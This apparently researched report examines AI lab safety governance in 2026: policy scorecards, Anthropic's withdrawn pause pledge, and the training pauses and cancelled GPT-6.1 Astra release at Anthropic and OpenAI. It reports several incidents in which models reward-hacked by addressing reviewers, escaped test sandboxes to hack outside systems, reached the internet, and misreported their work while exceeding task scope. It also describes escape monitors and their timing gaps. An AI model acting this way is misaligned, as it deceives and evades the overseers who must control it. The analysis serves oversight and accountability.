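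G42, an AI company in the United Arab Emirates, has a governance board made up of its two senior responsible-AI officials, its head of technology risk and its chief lawyer. No other company scores above 25 percent for such a committee. The researchers disclose that SaferAI helped G42 write its policy. NVIDIA describes risk teams with "the authority and expertise to intervene", which sounds closer to a power to stop something than anything OpenAI gives its SAG, although NVIDIA doesn't specify the roles. At Amazon, a worrying test result goes to the chief security officer, a lawyer and the head of the team developing the model, who probably has the most to lose of the three from a delay.

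Stelling and colleagues scored the policies in force in 2025, and some have changed since. Anthropic replaced its policy in February 2026 and dropped its promise to pause unilaterally, and OpenAI added its Frontier Governance Framework. Google DeepMind and xAI revised their policies during the study, and both scores fell. Google's earlier version named three internal councils that might review its decisions, but the later one refers only to an "appropriate governance function", so outsiders can no longer tell which body to ask about a launch. xAI changed "would" to "may" throughout and dropped a commitment to let outsiders test its safeguards.

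### Rules and conduct at xAI, Google and Meta

Because the researchers scored only published policies, they could not tell whether companies follow them, but they give one example of a company that did not. xAI had promised in its policy to share the results of its safety tests, then released Grok 4 in July 2025 without a model card, the document in which developers usually publish such results. A draft of the policy had also set thresholds for dangerous abilities. Grok 4 exceeded the hacking thresholds, and when xAI published the final policy in August, it had removed the thresholds. The researchers do not claim that xAI removed them because of Grok 4's results, but the timing looks bad.

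Google's case is less clear. It opened Gemini 2.5 Pro to the public in March 2025 and published a model card about three weeks later. Google told TechCrunch that the release was experimental and that it had already tested the model for safety. Several experts told TechCrunch that the card was sparse and did not mention Google's own safety framework. Google had promised the US government in 2023 that it would publish safety reports for significant new models. The delay shows that the launch did not depend on publishing documentation for outsiders, but it doesn't show whether anyone inside Google objected or whether that person could have stopped the release.

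Meta seems to have behaved better than one would expect from its low governance score. In September 2026 its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, said the company had delayed its Muse model over safety and security concerns, according to ETV Bharat. Meta's policy commits it to stop development if it cannot reduce a catastrophic risk, but only if the model would "uniquely enable" the harm, so the commitment may not cover a danger that another company's model already poses. If Zuckerberg's account is accurate, Meta delayed the model to reduce a risk, whether or not its policy required the delay.

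His account does not make clear who asked for the delay. Zuckerberg controls a majority of the votes at Meta, so nobody at the company could have imposed it on him. He also mentioned it while suggesting that the industry as a whole did not need to slow down, and an example of a company restraining itself helped that argument. The delay is some evidence about Zuckerberg's priorities but little evidence about the authority of Meta's safety staff, who may have successfully argued for it or been told of the decision afterwards.

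These three cases are too few to show whether companies with better rules behave better, especially since people notice a missing document more easily than a quietly postponed launch.

### What the scores measure

A framework score covers many things a company can put in writing, including formal authority, which it measures only coarsely. OpenAI and the South Korean company Naver both score 90 percent for having a board committee that oversees risk. But Naver's board or its risk committee makes the final decision, while OpenAI's chief executive decides and the board may reverse the decision, which requires directors to notice a problem and act on it.

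The weights also mean that a veto would barely change a company's total score. The criteria most directly about the SAG and the SSC account for about 3 of OpenAI's 33 points. OpenAI already scores 50 percent on the most relevant one, which is whether the company has people who can challenge management. If it gave the SAG a veto that the chief executive could not override, and received full marks for it, its total would rise by only 0.4 points (0.25 × 0.20 × ⅙ × 50). A detailed description of its computer security could add several times as much. The weighting is defensible in a study of risk management as a whole, but the individual items are a better guide than the ranking to who can stop a launch.

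Stelling and colleagues put Meta slightly ahead of Google DeepMind, 21 percent to 20, but AI Lab Watch, a scorecard that covers more of what companies do, gives Google DeepMind 20 percent and Meta 5. Stelling and colleagues attribute the difference to Meta's more explicit written commitments. They also suggest that companies that don't build the most advanced models sometimes have the best rules because they face less pressure to carry them out, so an ambitious policy restricts them little. G42's committee may be excellent, but it has probably never had to hold back a model that competitors were about to beat.

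A company may also have strict internal rules that it doesn't publish, perhaps to avoid fines under California's SB 53, so a low score doesn't prove that safety staff are powerless.

Written rules give outsiders something to hold a company to. xAI broke its own policy when it released Grok 4 without a model card. Google DeepMind's policy, at least in the version from later that year, doesn't promise to publish one. A count of broken promises would favour the companies with the weakest rules, because they have fewer promises to break.

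## Anthropic's pause pledge and the pauses of 2026

In 2023 Anthropic, which came first in that comparison, promised to stop training more powerful models if its safeguards fell behind. This was a much harder promise to keep than one to publish a model card. Anthropic withdrew it in February 2026, but still paused some of its training and testing within six months. Outsiders can therefore compare the company's conduct with and without a written commitment.

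### Who decides under the current policy

Version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), the latest, took effect on 8 July. It relies on Risk Reports, which the company publishes every three to six months to explain what its models can do, what safeguards they have and why the benefits justify the remaining risk. In-house experts draft each report and colleagues criticise it. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer (RSO), who is in charge of carrying out the policy, then make the "ultimate determination" on the assessment and on any plans to develop or release models.

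If both must agree, the RSO formally has a veto. But the policy has no procedure for what happens if they disagree, and its governance rules don't cover who appoints or can dismiss the RSO. According to Transformer's *The end of voluntary pauses*, the RSO is Jared Kaplan, a co-founder and the chief scientist. A co-founder is harder to sideline than an ordinary employee. But he is also one of the executives whose decisions a safety team might want to stop, so his veto doesn't give the safety staff the power to stop them.

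The board of directors and the Long-Term Benefit Trust stand above the executives. Anthropic set up the trust so that people without a financial interest in the company would eventually choose most of the directors.

| | Can approve or block | Gives advice or receives information |
|---|---|---|
| Chief executive and RSO | Risk Reports and the plans that depend on them | |
| Board | Changes to the policy; Risk Reports that lean heavily on marginal risk | Other Risk Reports, after the decision; choice of outside reviewers |
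| Long-Term Benefit Trust | Risk Reports that lean heavily on marginal risk; choice of outside reviewers | Other Risk Reports, after the decision; changes to the policy |
| In-house experts | Nothing | Draft the Risk Reports and comment on them |

Marginal risk is the danger Anthropic's models add to the danger already posed by rivals' models. If the company wants to go ahead mainly because others would anyway, both the board and the trust must approve. This is a real check, but the executives presumably judge whether the argument played "a major role". They could keep the decision to themselves by concluding that the risk is acceptable in absolute terms.

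Since April 2026, the trust has also been able to demand an outside review of a Risk Report. The directors automatically receive the staff's criticisms with each report. OpenAI made a similar promise in 2023 but left it out of its 2025 framework. However, Anthropic's directors receive the criticisms after the executives have decided, so a worried director would have to get a decision reversed.

### How staff can report a breach

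Anthropic's employees can report a suspected breach of the policy anonymously or under their own names. They can choose between the RSO and at least one executive who does not report to the RSO. If the complaint is about the RSO, a board member must receive it. The policy has no similar rule for complaints about the chief executive. Anthropic promises to investigate promptly, protect the employee from retaliation and update the board every quarter. It must tell the board immediately about any confirmed breach that creates a material safety risk, and it may tell the public.

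The company also promises not to use non-disparagement agreements to stop current or former employees from raising safety concerns in public. At least 200 employees see each Risk Report without redactions. (Until July, everyone with regular clearance did.)

These are better protections than OpenAI's staff had in 2024. But they apply only to breaches, and a reckless decision made by the correct procedure is not a breach. The yearly outside review of Anthropic's compliance has the same limitation, since it covers procedure and not results. An employee who thinks a launch is dangerous but properly approved can only criticise the Risk Report, and a director may not read the criticism.

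### The old pledge and its replacement

The first version of the policy, from September 2023, consisted of if-then commitments. If a model reached a certain level of ability, Anthropic would need stricter safeguards before going further. Semafor called this a binary trigger because the company would stop training past the threshold unless it could be certain of safety. When Anthropic revised the policy in October 2024, it said it was keeping its commitment "not to train or deploy models unless we have implemented adequate safeguards".

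The pledge always left room for responses short of a pause. Under version 2.2 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy*, from May 2025, if a model needed the stricter safeguards before the company could put them in place, Anthropic would "act promptly to reduce interim risk to acceptable levels". Anthropic itself judged whether a model had crossed a threshold and what level of risk was acceptable.

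Version 3.0 separated what Anthropic will do by itself from what it thinks the whole industry should do. It introduced the Risk Reports and a public list of safety goals, which the company grades itself on but does not treat as binding. It kept a duty to delay development or release in two situations:

- Anthropic has a "highly capable" model, or is about to, and has clear evidence that no competitor will have one soon. It must then delay as needed until it can make a strong case that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer believes it has a significant lead.
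- Anthropic has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model, or close to having one, can make a strong case for safety. It must then delay until its own precautions are as good as theirs.

A single careless competitor close to the frontier would release Anthropic from both duties. The bar for "highly capable" is also very high. A model meets it if it could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at no more than about five times the cost, or if AI progress doubles in speed, probably because AI is doing the research. In Anthropic's example, computing power and algorithmic efficiency each triple in a normal year, for a ninefold gain. Doubling the speed would fit two such years into one, for an 81-fold gain (9 × 9).

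After readers complained that parts of the new text were unclear, Anthropic added in April that it remained free to pause whenever it saw fit. Any company has that freedom, and the addition does not commit Anthropic to anything.

### Anthropic's reasons and its critics

Anthropic (2026) explained the change in a post published with version 3.0. One problem was that the thresholds had turned out to be vague. Anthropic's models passed most of the quick biology tests, so it could no longer argue that the risk was low, but passing did not show that the risk was high. It had supported a long laboratory trial to find out, but the results were still ambiguous, and more powerful models are available by the time such studies finish.

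The company also said that policy in Washington had shifted towards competitiveness and that one company could not achieve some of the later safeguards alone. RAND, a research organisation, had described security against the most capable state hackers as "currently not possible". Anthropic could have defined the later levels to be easy to meet, but it thought this would defeat the purpose.

Its main argument is that if the careful developers stop and the others continue, the least careful ones set the pace. Kaplan told Transformer that a company that stopped training would lose its credibility on risk.

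The strength of this argument depends on the danger. A terrorist who wants help with a weapon needs only one unguarded model, so Anthropic achieves little by withholding its own if two rivals offer theirs. But a lab that stops reduces the risk of accidents with its own models, whatever its rivals do. Suppose each of three labs has an independent 10 percent chance of a serious accident in a year. The chance of at least one accident is 1 − 0.9³, or about 27 percent. If one lab stops and the other two continue, it falls to 19 percent. The argument is therefore weakest for models that act dangerously inside the company or during its tests.

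Transformer also reports an argument from Holden Karnofsky, one of the originators of this kind of policy, that the old commitments pressured people to play down a model's capabilities in internal assessments. This is plausible, but the new policy has a milder version of the same problem, since admitting that a decision rests on marginal risk brings in the board and the trust.

Critics mostly accept that Anthropic's reasoning is coherent, but object to what the company gives up. Shakeel Hashim wrote in Transformer that where Anthropic says it "cannot" commit unilaterally, "will not" would be more accurate. The blogger thezvi, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, summarised the new position as permission to release a potentially unsafe model if someone else did it first. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #69* describes the change as part of a trend in which labs weaken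 their commitments as the profits at stake grow, and says that none of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind has a robust commitment against releasing a model it considers highly dangerous.

Hashim is right about the wording. Anthropic was able to pause, but it decided that pausing would sacrifice too much for what it would achieve. The strongest argument for the new system is that it produces information. GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* says the company can use the Risk Reports to signal that it considers the industry's risk unacceptably high, even if it goes ahead.

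In its August 2026 report, Anthropic raised its estimate of the risk of catastrophe from misaligned models from "very low" to "low". It also disclosed that its filters against biological weapons had not been running on 133 million conversations with contractors, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*. The gap lasted from May 2025 to April 2026. The old pledge was in force for most of that time but did not ensure that the filters were on.

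### What Anthropic stopped in 2026

Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts*, published on 31 August 2026, describes several interruptions to the company's work. The first was in February, during reinforcement learning, a stage of training in which a model learns by trial and error to earn rewards. Claude Mythos Preview had begun writing notes to "the reviewer" in its code, even on tasks that mentioned no reviewer. Anthropic took this as a sign of reward hacking, or earning the reward without properly doing the task. It threw away three days of training and resumed from an earlier point.

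By spring the company was producing training environments, the practice tasks for this stage, faster than it could check them. It had also accidentally trained some models on their own written reasoning, which could teach them to leave their actual reasoning out of what they write. In April it froze all changes to the environments for about a month. It found problems in more than 10 percent of the environments and put those back into use only after repairing them.

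Early the same month, Anthropic began a company-wide effort to improve security. It moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy, and some researchers switched from training models to working on safeguards. Product teams stopped developing most new features. Each team had to meet strict exit criteria before returning to its old work, and most had done so by early summer. Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026) lists this effort among the changes Anthropic disclosed after that summer's incidents, but the company had begun it months earlier, as Nolan's *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks* (2026) also reports.

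A letter to Anthropic from the office of US Representative Casar gives the dates of what followed. On 21 July OpenAI disclosed that its agents had broken out of a test, and two days later Anthropic began reviewing the records of its own tests. On 30 July Anthropic reported that Claude models had gained unauthorised access to real computer systems in three incidents. An outside tester had left an internet connection open by mistake. In August the UK's AI Security Institute reported that Claude Mythos 5 had also taken unauthorised actions online during one of the institute's tests. In all these cases the models were deliberately run without their usual safeguards against hacking.

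Anthropic then paused three kinds of work on unreleased models:

| Paused work | Duration | Position on 31 August |
|---|---|---|
| Hacking tests by outside organisations | Not given | Resumed, with new rules for the testers |
| Anthropic's own hacking tests | "Briefly" | Resumed, with live monitoring and stronger isolation |
| Higher-risk reinforcement learning environments | Several weeks | Most reinforcement learning resumed; some environments still paused |

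The other environments were still on hold pending a manual check or a better version of the new monitoring tool. In the hacking tests, this tool looks for attempts to escape. When it finds one, it blocks the action before it runs, ends the task and alerts a person. Anthropic told Axios that it had paused training environments to allow time to install such monitoring and strengthen the sealed environments in which its models work.

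The spring security work did not prevent any of these incidents. Anthropic said the work had overlooked evaluations, especially those run by outsiders. The earliest incident happened in April, the month Anthropic reassigned its engineers, and nobody noticed it for about three months. Casar argues in the letter that Anthropic's own systems might never have caught the incidents. In a September follow-up, Anthropic acknowledged that its pre-release checks had given it no warning of misalignment this severe.

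### Who ordered the stops

No available source shows that safety staff ordered the summer pauses. Anthropic wrote that "we" paused the work, without naming anyone. The policy gives final decisions to the chief executive and the RSO, so they probably approved the pauses, but someone on a safety team may have proposed them or started them before getting approval.

Employees were applying pressure. Nolan reports that more than 1,100 people at four AI companies signed an open letter asking the US government to help build a way to slow development if needed. Some in the industry attributed the pauses to the letter. But Amodei and Kaplan signed it too, so it can't show whether employees changed the executives' minds or the executives already agreed.

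The best evidence of staff authority comes from April. Anthropic says its security team "proactively directed" the company-wide effort, which took priority over other work, including research, where necessary. If that is accurate, people whose job was to reduce risk persuaded or instructed product teams to stop building features for weeks. But this is the company's own flattering account, and it leaves unclear whether the team could give such an order or needed executives' approval first. Moving 150 engineers almost certainly required that approval. In Aghion and Tirole's terms, the security team seems to have had real authority, at least that spring, whatever its formal rights were.

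### Did the pledge ever bind the company?

Semafor reported that a board member defended the new policy as an alternative to "tying [ourselves] to the mast". In the *Odyssey*, the sailors refuse to untie Odysseus when he begs them to. Nobody at Anthropic had a similar power to refuse to release the company from its pledge. Its chief executive and board approved version 3.0 unanimously, according to Slashdot's *Anthropic Drops Flagship Safety Pledge*, a summary of a TIME report.

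Before that, an Anthropic spokesperson had denied that the company could change its policy at any time. In Obsolete's *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments*, the spokesperson cited a defined process: the chief executive and the RSO propose changes, and the board approves them after consulting the trust. This process prevents hasty changes, but it lets the two people the policy restrains most propose loosening it, and the trust cannot refuse. Obsolete also reported that the trust appeared to have appointed fewer directors than had been promised, though it may have caught up since.

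The company had changed inconvenient rules before. Its public list of revisions includes a review of its first year under the policy (Anthropic, 2026). That year it finished one round of tests three days late, and it then extended the interval between tests from three months to six, saying it wanted to avoid rushed work. In May 2025, the month it first applied its stricter security standard, it narrowed the standard to exclude sophisticated insiders. It said the main danger came from large numbers of users getting around the safeguards, not from employees stealing a model. Both changes are defensible and the company disclosed them, but an outsider reading the policy in 2024 could not have relied on its details a year later.

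Still, the pledge did bind Anthropic at times. The company says the pledge forced it to develop filters against biological weapons, which it needed to launch stronger models. It also applied the stricter safeguards when it was unsure whether a model had crossed the threshold. The pledge seems to have worked while compliance was manageable. Anthropic says the burden of those safeguards was reasonable but that later levels might have been impossible to meet alone, and it withdrew the pledge before reaching them. Outsiders learned that the company would accept a moderate burden for safety, but they never saw it face the large one the pledge was meant for.

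### Are the pauses better evidence?

The policy did not clearly require the summer pauses. The old version might not have required them either, since its thresholds concerned a model's abilities, while these incidents came from badly configured tests and a model's willingness to do harm. Anthropic chose to make this sacrifice, which is normally better evidence of commitment than an untested promise.

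The sacrifice is hard to measure, however. Anthropic hasn't published how much training it lost, and lower-risk training apparently continued. It also had other reasons to pause. OpenAI had already announced a pause of its own, and both companies were reportedly preparing to sell shares to the public. Another break-in would have been very expensive. A company that cared only about its reputation might well have done the same.

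Suppose, again with invented numbers, that a committed lab has an 80 percent chance of pausing after such incidents and an uncommitted one has a 60 percent chance. The formula from the earlier worked example then gives a 57 percent probability (0.8 / 1.4) that a lab that pauses is committed, about the same as for a veto that exists only on paper.

The April freeze looks more informative because no scandal had forced it. If 40 percent of committed labs and 15 percent of uncommitted ones would do it, the probability that the lab is committed rises from 50 percent to 0.4 / 0.55, or 73 percent. The 15 percent figure shouldn't be much lower, because defective training tasks also make a worse product, which gives uncommitted labs a reason to freeze too.

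The pauses are stronger evidence of commitment than the pledge, mainly because nobody outside Anthropic was demanding some of them. Unlike a good rule, though, a pause in August gives a regulator little basis for predicting what Anthropic will do next year if a competitor is close behind and there has been no recent embarrassment. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee, told Nolan that the industry needs "predictable, verifiable pacing" and not "just ad hoc decisions to slow down". Anthropic says it also wants a verifiable system for the whole industry, and in September it promised to admit embedded assessors.

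The April reassignment was a budget decision as well as a use of authority. If the 150 engineers each spent ten weeks on security, reliability and privacy, Anthropic put about 29 person-years into that work (150 × 10 / 52). The security team had the extra people because it had first convinced the company to put other work aside. Someone who saw only the headcount would miss this and conclude that the company had a generous safety budget. The Superalignment team, by contrast, lacked the influence to collect the compute it had been promised. An outsider who counted the extra engineers and the security team's influence as separate signs of commitment would be counting the same decision twice.

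## OpenAI's paused training and cancelled release in 2026

OpenAI also interrupted training and testing of its own models several times between July and September 2026, then cancelled a release planned for October. Outsiders know a good deal about why because the company gave reasons for these decisions, but they know very little about who inside the company wanted them.

### The Hugging Face incident and an earlier warning

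In July 2026, OpenAI models escaped the sealed environment where the company was testing them and broke into parts of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. Nobody had told them to do this. OpenAI disclosed the attack on 21 July. Its next flagship model, Astra, was not involved, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff*.

Months earlier, two employees had emailed top executives with concerns that OpenAI was not properly monitoring its newest models during tests, according to a New York Times investigation reprinted by DT Next as *OpenAI Ignored Employees Who Warned It Wasn't Doing Enough About Security*. The executives replied that the tests had to go ahead as quickly as possible so that the models could come out on time. The employees said OpenAI added no security measures. An OpenAI spokesman, Drew Pusateri, told the Times that the company takes all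 security concerns seriously and has internal channels for reporting them.

The reporters saw the messages, so this account doesn't depend only on people's memories. The two employees also seem to have been right about the gap in monitoring. OpenAI acknowledged in August that it had focused its monitoring on the work it considered riskiest and had not covered every run in which a model used tools. It then extended the monitoring, roughly as the employees had wanted, but only after an attack on another company.

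Staff told the newspaper that Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, and Dane Stuckey, its chief information security officer, made many daily security decisions, and that Altman was not closely involved. If so, an employee who thought a test was unsafe would usually have had to persuade one of those two.

### The pauses from July to September

OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026), published the day before the company disclosed the Hugging Face attack, describes the first pause that OpenAI disclosed that summer. OpenAI had given some employees a model trained to work on long tasks, and it paused access after the model failed in ways that the usual tests had not caught. It built new tests and monitoring before restoring limited access.

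More stops followed over the next ten weeks:

| When | What OpenAI stopped | Stated reason | How long |
|---|---|---|---|
| Disclosed 20 July | Staff access to a long-running model | Failures that earlier tests had missed | Not given; limited access restored |
| After the July attack | Frontier models in research clusters that could run code or use tools with internet access | The Hugging Face incident | Varied; some work was still paused on 18 August |
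| Announced 18 August | Reinforcement learning on the latest models intended for release | Time to secure research environments and extend monitoring | Two weeks |
| Announced 18 August | The largest planned reinforcement learning run | More evidence of alignment needed | Still on hold that day |
| After 20 September | Training and evaluation of the most capable models | A model in training had reached the internet | 11 days |
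| Confirmed 28 September | Release of GPT-6.1 Astra | Poor results on honesty and staying within scope | Cancelled |

OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) attributes the August pause to the Hugging Face incident and to preliminary evidence that Astra might reach the "Critical" level for hacking under the Preparedness Framework. The framework requires safeguards during the development of such a model, so the company's written rules probably called for at least some of this caution. That makes the pause less voluntary than Anthropic's summer pauses, though following a rule at some expense is also some evidence of commitment.

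The post appeared under the company's name. Altman added on X that OpenAI had always said it would act if its models' abilities were advancing faster than its safety work. Both he and the company wrote "we", so their statements don't show whether safety staff demanded the pause, recommended it or heard about it afterwards.

OpenAI said that its new security standards had brought "great cost and delays to frontier research", but gave no figure. Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026) reports that a significant number of Astra workloads stayed paused until engineers could move them to more secure environments, and that OpenAI moved safety and alignment work first.

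A pause like this can increase the safety share of a lab's computing without giving safety staff any more computing. Suppose they normally use 5 of every 100 units. If they keep using 5 while everyone else loses half of the remaining 95, the safety share rises to 5 / 52.5, or 9.5 percent. Someone who compared the August percentage with June's might conclude that the lab had nearly doubled its safety budget. In fact, the lab had changed who could keep working. That is arguably a better sign of its priorities, but it would disappear from the figures as soon as the other teams resumed work.

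Outsiders disagreed less about the August pause than one might expect. Helen Toner, the former OpenAI director, saw it as a positive sign and a possible guide for the future. She thought pacing meant that labs give themselves "enough time" to meet reasonable safety standards, and that the length of a delay mattered less. Andrew Freedman, who runs the safety nonprofit Fathom, told Axios that OpenAI was making a legitimate effort. He also thought more of its researchers would have left without a pause. Several senior people had recently left, including Johannes Heidecke, the head of safety systems.

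If Freedman is right about the researchers, they had some real authority that no rule gave them. OpenAI's staff used the same kind of leverage in 2023, when they threatened to leave unless Altman returned. But a company under pressure to keep its researchers may not know which of their objections to act on, and researchers lose this leverage once they leave.

The timing makes the August pause somewhat more informative. Four days earlier, Anthropic had said that it wouldn't need to pause its most capable models if it followed its own safeguards. OpenAI announced a slowdown while its closest rival was publicly declining one and both companies were preparing to sell shares. Anthropic disclosed its own pauses at the end of the month. But OpenAI had just let its models break into another company, so it had more to repair.

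The September pause followed a much smaller incident on 20 September, when a model in training found a gap in OpenAI's internet restrictions and sent queries to a public chatbot. OpenAI then stopped training and evaluating its most capable models for 11 days, according to *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情*, the Chinese technology site IT之家's summary of a November company post. OpenAI had first announced the pause within days of the incident. As before, the announcement came from the company, and the accounts do not name any individual as having made the decision.

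One could read this as progress, because OpenAI stopped more work over a few chatbot queries than it had over some earlier failures. It is also evidence that the August repairs were incomplete. That month the company had described new network controls meant to stop a single compromised task from reaching the internet by itself. It had only started applying the stricter requirements, so they may not yet have covered the system that failed.

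InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026), a Greek report from 1 December, relays OpenAI's statement that the September pause put it at a competitive disadvantage. OpenAI also said that it made such choices without knowing whether other labs applied comparable standards.

Pauses of two weeks and 11 days are a bigger sacrifice than they sound, because labs now release models very quickly. OpenAI had planned to release GPT-6.1 Astra one to two months after its predecessor. If both pauses held up the same models, they delayed them by 25 days, or roughly 40 to 80 percent of the planned time between those two releases. OpenAI probably lost less than that, since it could use the time for other research and smaller training runs.

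### The cancelled release of GPT-6.1 Astra

On 28 September, The Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI had scrapped the release of GPT-6.1 Astra, and the company confirmed it the same day. Rai (2026) reports in *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* that OpenAI had intended to put the model into ChatGPT and its programming tool, Codex.

Saachi Jain, who had become head of safety systems, explained the decision to reporters, saying the model had done worse than GPT-6 Astra in two areas. The first was honesty about its own work, as it did not always tell users truthfully what it had or hadn't done. The second was what OpenAI calls scope authorisation. The model would push ahead with a task without asking permission, and sometimes turned to outside tools and services even when that might be unsafe. These details come from passages of the Journal's article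 that thezvi quotes in *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*.

Jain told reporters that the model "didn't quite meet the bar" on either count, and that anything to do with safety and alignment involves a trade-off. Jain also said that OpenAI wants its model development to be safe both inside the company and when a model reaches users (Ray, 2026, *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*).

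OpenAI hopes to put the base model behind GPT-6.1 Astra through more reinforcement learning and use it for later versions of GPT-6. The company told the Journal that Astra was a separate case from the models whose training it had paused the week before. Somebody therefore had to decide on the cancellation based on the test results, since it didn't follow automatically from the September pause.

This is the clearest example so far of OpenAI acting on a warning before the public had access to the model. After the sycophantic update of April 2025, the company promised to treat deception and similar problems as reasons to block a launch. A year and a half later, it held back a flagship model for such a reason. Researchers had raised the concerns during internal testing, as the two employees had raised theirs earlier in the year, but this time OpenAI changed its release plans.

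The decision could also hurt OpenAI's business. *Scrapping Astra 6.1 looks like a good call* (Jackson, 2026), an article for Transformer, points out that it came the day before OpenAI's developer conference and that some users were promising to switch to Anthropic. Thezvi thought Anthropic already had the best model at the high end. Jackson also expected people to call the announcement a publicity stunt, since AI executives have often benefited from making their products sound dangerous. But he saw signs that investors were reacting badly to talk of safety problems, which OpenAI must have noticed.

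The cancellation would have made commercial sense even for a company that cared little about catastrophe. A programmer who asks a model to fix one file does not want it to change ten others and then misreport what it did. Altman told CNBC that the decision was part of the normal course of business because the model would not have been good for users. OpenAI also still had a new product to sell, since GPT-6 Astra was less than a month old. Holding back a model that customers would have loved, because of a danger they would never have noticed, would be much stronger evidence of a commitment to safety.

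It is also hard to know how high "the bar" was. The publicly reported results compare the new model with the old one, and a rule against getting worse only holds a new model to the standard of the last release. On the day the cancellation became public, the UK's AI Security Institute reported that GPT-6 Astra, already on the market, had carried out unsanctioned attacks in simulations more often than earlier OpenAI models. This shows that a model can pass OpenAI's release decision and still behave badly in another organization's tests, but it doesn't show that the bar was too low, because the institute and OpenAI were running different tests.

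No available source describes a veto by safety staff. Rai presents the cancellation as OpenAI's decision, and Jackson calls it "seemingly unilateral" on the company's part. In the passages thezvi quotes, researchers raise concerns and then "the company" decides not to ship. Jain speaks for the decision but doesn't claim to have made it. Leadership decides on releases under the Preparedness Framework, so most likely safety staff reported bad results and leadership agreed with them.

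That would still give safety staff some real authority in Aghion and Tirole's sense, because Jain's team presumably knew more about the test results than Altman did. But nobody has reported a disagreement about this model, so the case can't show what would have happened if Altman had wanted to launch anyway.

### A safety case before training continues

On the day it confirmed the cancellation, OpenAI published guidelines that would give particular people the power to stop a training run. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* states that structured safety documentation "should be required before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning training run". Ideally, that documentation would amount to a safety case. OpenAI called safety cases an "aspirational north star" and admitted that making them as rigorous as those in aviation or nuclear power would be hard, because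 each new level of ability brings behaviour nobody has seen before.

The opening is worded as a recommendation. OpenAI described these as initial guidelines, expected them to change, and said it was still working on a framework to turn them into rules. Some press reports sounded firmer. *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, an article by 卜 on the Chinese financial site Wallstreetcn, describes most of them as requirements but adds that OpenAI was still putting them into practice. IT之家's *OpenAI 提出前沿 AI 训练安全指导原则* likewise reports that implementation had begun.

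According to 卜, a safety case would cover three kinds of protection: training that discourages bad behaviour (for example, by finding and repairing practice tasks that a model can cheat on), containment, and live monitoring. The training team would write the case. Someone else would then look for flaws in it and assess the risk independently in a dissenting report, which the team would have to answer.

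The phrase for that person in 卜's Chinese account can mean either a member of another team or another member of the same one, and the difference matters. Someone from another team would find it easier to be blunt. A colleague on the same team would know the run best, but might have spent months on it and share a manager with the people whose work the report criticises.

Either version would improve on an email to an executive. Rosenbacke and colleagues want staff to object before a decision, and here the decision-makers would read the objection in their file. Writing it would also be somebody's job, so nobody would have to volunteer and be seen as a troublemaker. That protection has limits at OpenAI, which fired three safety researchers in October. This is true even if the company fired them for mishandling sensitive information and not for raising concerns, as it maintains in Financial Express'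 *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after ‘significant breach of trust’*.

The case and the dissent would then go to the head or vice president of research, the head of safety and the chief scientist, any of whom could veto the run alone. This power goes further than the advisory role OpenAI's earlier rules gave the Safety Advisory Group (SAG), and resembles the vetoes Akash proposed for the 2023 framework.

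Of the three, only the head of safety has safety as a main job. The research head and the chief scientist are responsible for making the models better, and a cancelled run would set back their programme. They may well be conscientious and may understand the technical risks better than anyone, but the head of safety's veto adds the most to what executives could already do. Thezvi would also give vetoes to the board and to members of the technical staff, so that the power to object is not limited to one level of management.

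Neither Chinese report explains whether the chief executive could override the veto, or how secure the head of safety's job would be after using it. Heidecke's departure shows how quickly a senior safety post can change hands, whatever his reasons were.

The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* notes another limitation: the guidelines cover only reinforcement learning, not a model's use inside the company or its release to the public. Even if they had been in force all summer, nobody could have used these vetoes to block the launch of GPT-6.1 Astra. The vetoes apply to the first of the three approvals a model needs, which makes sense if training itself is dangerous, as the Hugging Face incident suggests testing can be.

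Other parts of the guidelines would make the vetoes more useful. The board's Safety and Security Committee (SSC) would have access to the safety cases, and auditors would have enough access to check them. A director could then see the argument for a run without depending on an executive's summary. The leaders in charge of a run would be accountable for its safety case in their performance reviews. OpenAI would also have a plan ready for pausing every affected run if somebody found a new flaw that undermined the argument, such as a security hole.

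### Pausing when nobody answers

Under the guidelines, a run would also stop automatically if an urgent safety alert went unanswered for too long. OpenAI was already using a weaker version, which it described in its August post. That system looks for unauthorised access, data theft and attempts to defeat safeguards. When it finds a likely breach of a critical security boundary, it pages the safety, security and research teams. If they can't establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity.

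This is the closest thing in the 2026 documents to the andon cord on Toyota's production line. The on-call staff only have to be unsure that the model is safe; they don't have to convince an executive that it is dangerous. If they run out of time, training is supposed to stop, whereas a launch can go ahead if the SAG runs out of time.

OpenAI wrote that it "expected" the teams to pause, but people can be tempted to keep going at three in the morning when a run is expensive and the last four alarms were false. An automatic pause removes that temptation, at least when nobody responds. If somebody acknowledges the alert and then hesitates, pausing still depends on the older expectation.

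The process can also be slow compared with the software it supervises. OpenAI aimed to send an alert within 30 minutes of noticing suspicious activity, and staff had another 30 to clear it, so a model could carry on for an hour. By November the company had built a "Control Room" that could cut off a research model's output within 35 seconds of a stop order, according to IT之家's report on the November post. Nearly all of the remaining delay comes from deciding whether to give the order.

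To check whether this authority is real, an outsider could ask how often the on-call teams have paused a run, how much computing time was lost, and whether anyone criticised them for a false alarm. OpenAI could publish the answers without revealing anything about a model. They would be better evidence of the safety staff's standing than the dates of the big pauses, because senior leaders may have ordered all of those.

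### What changed by November

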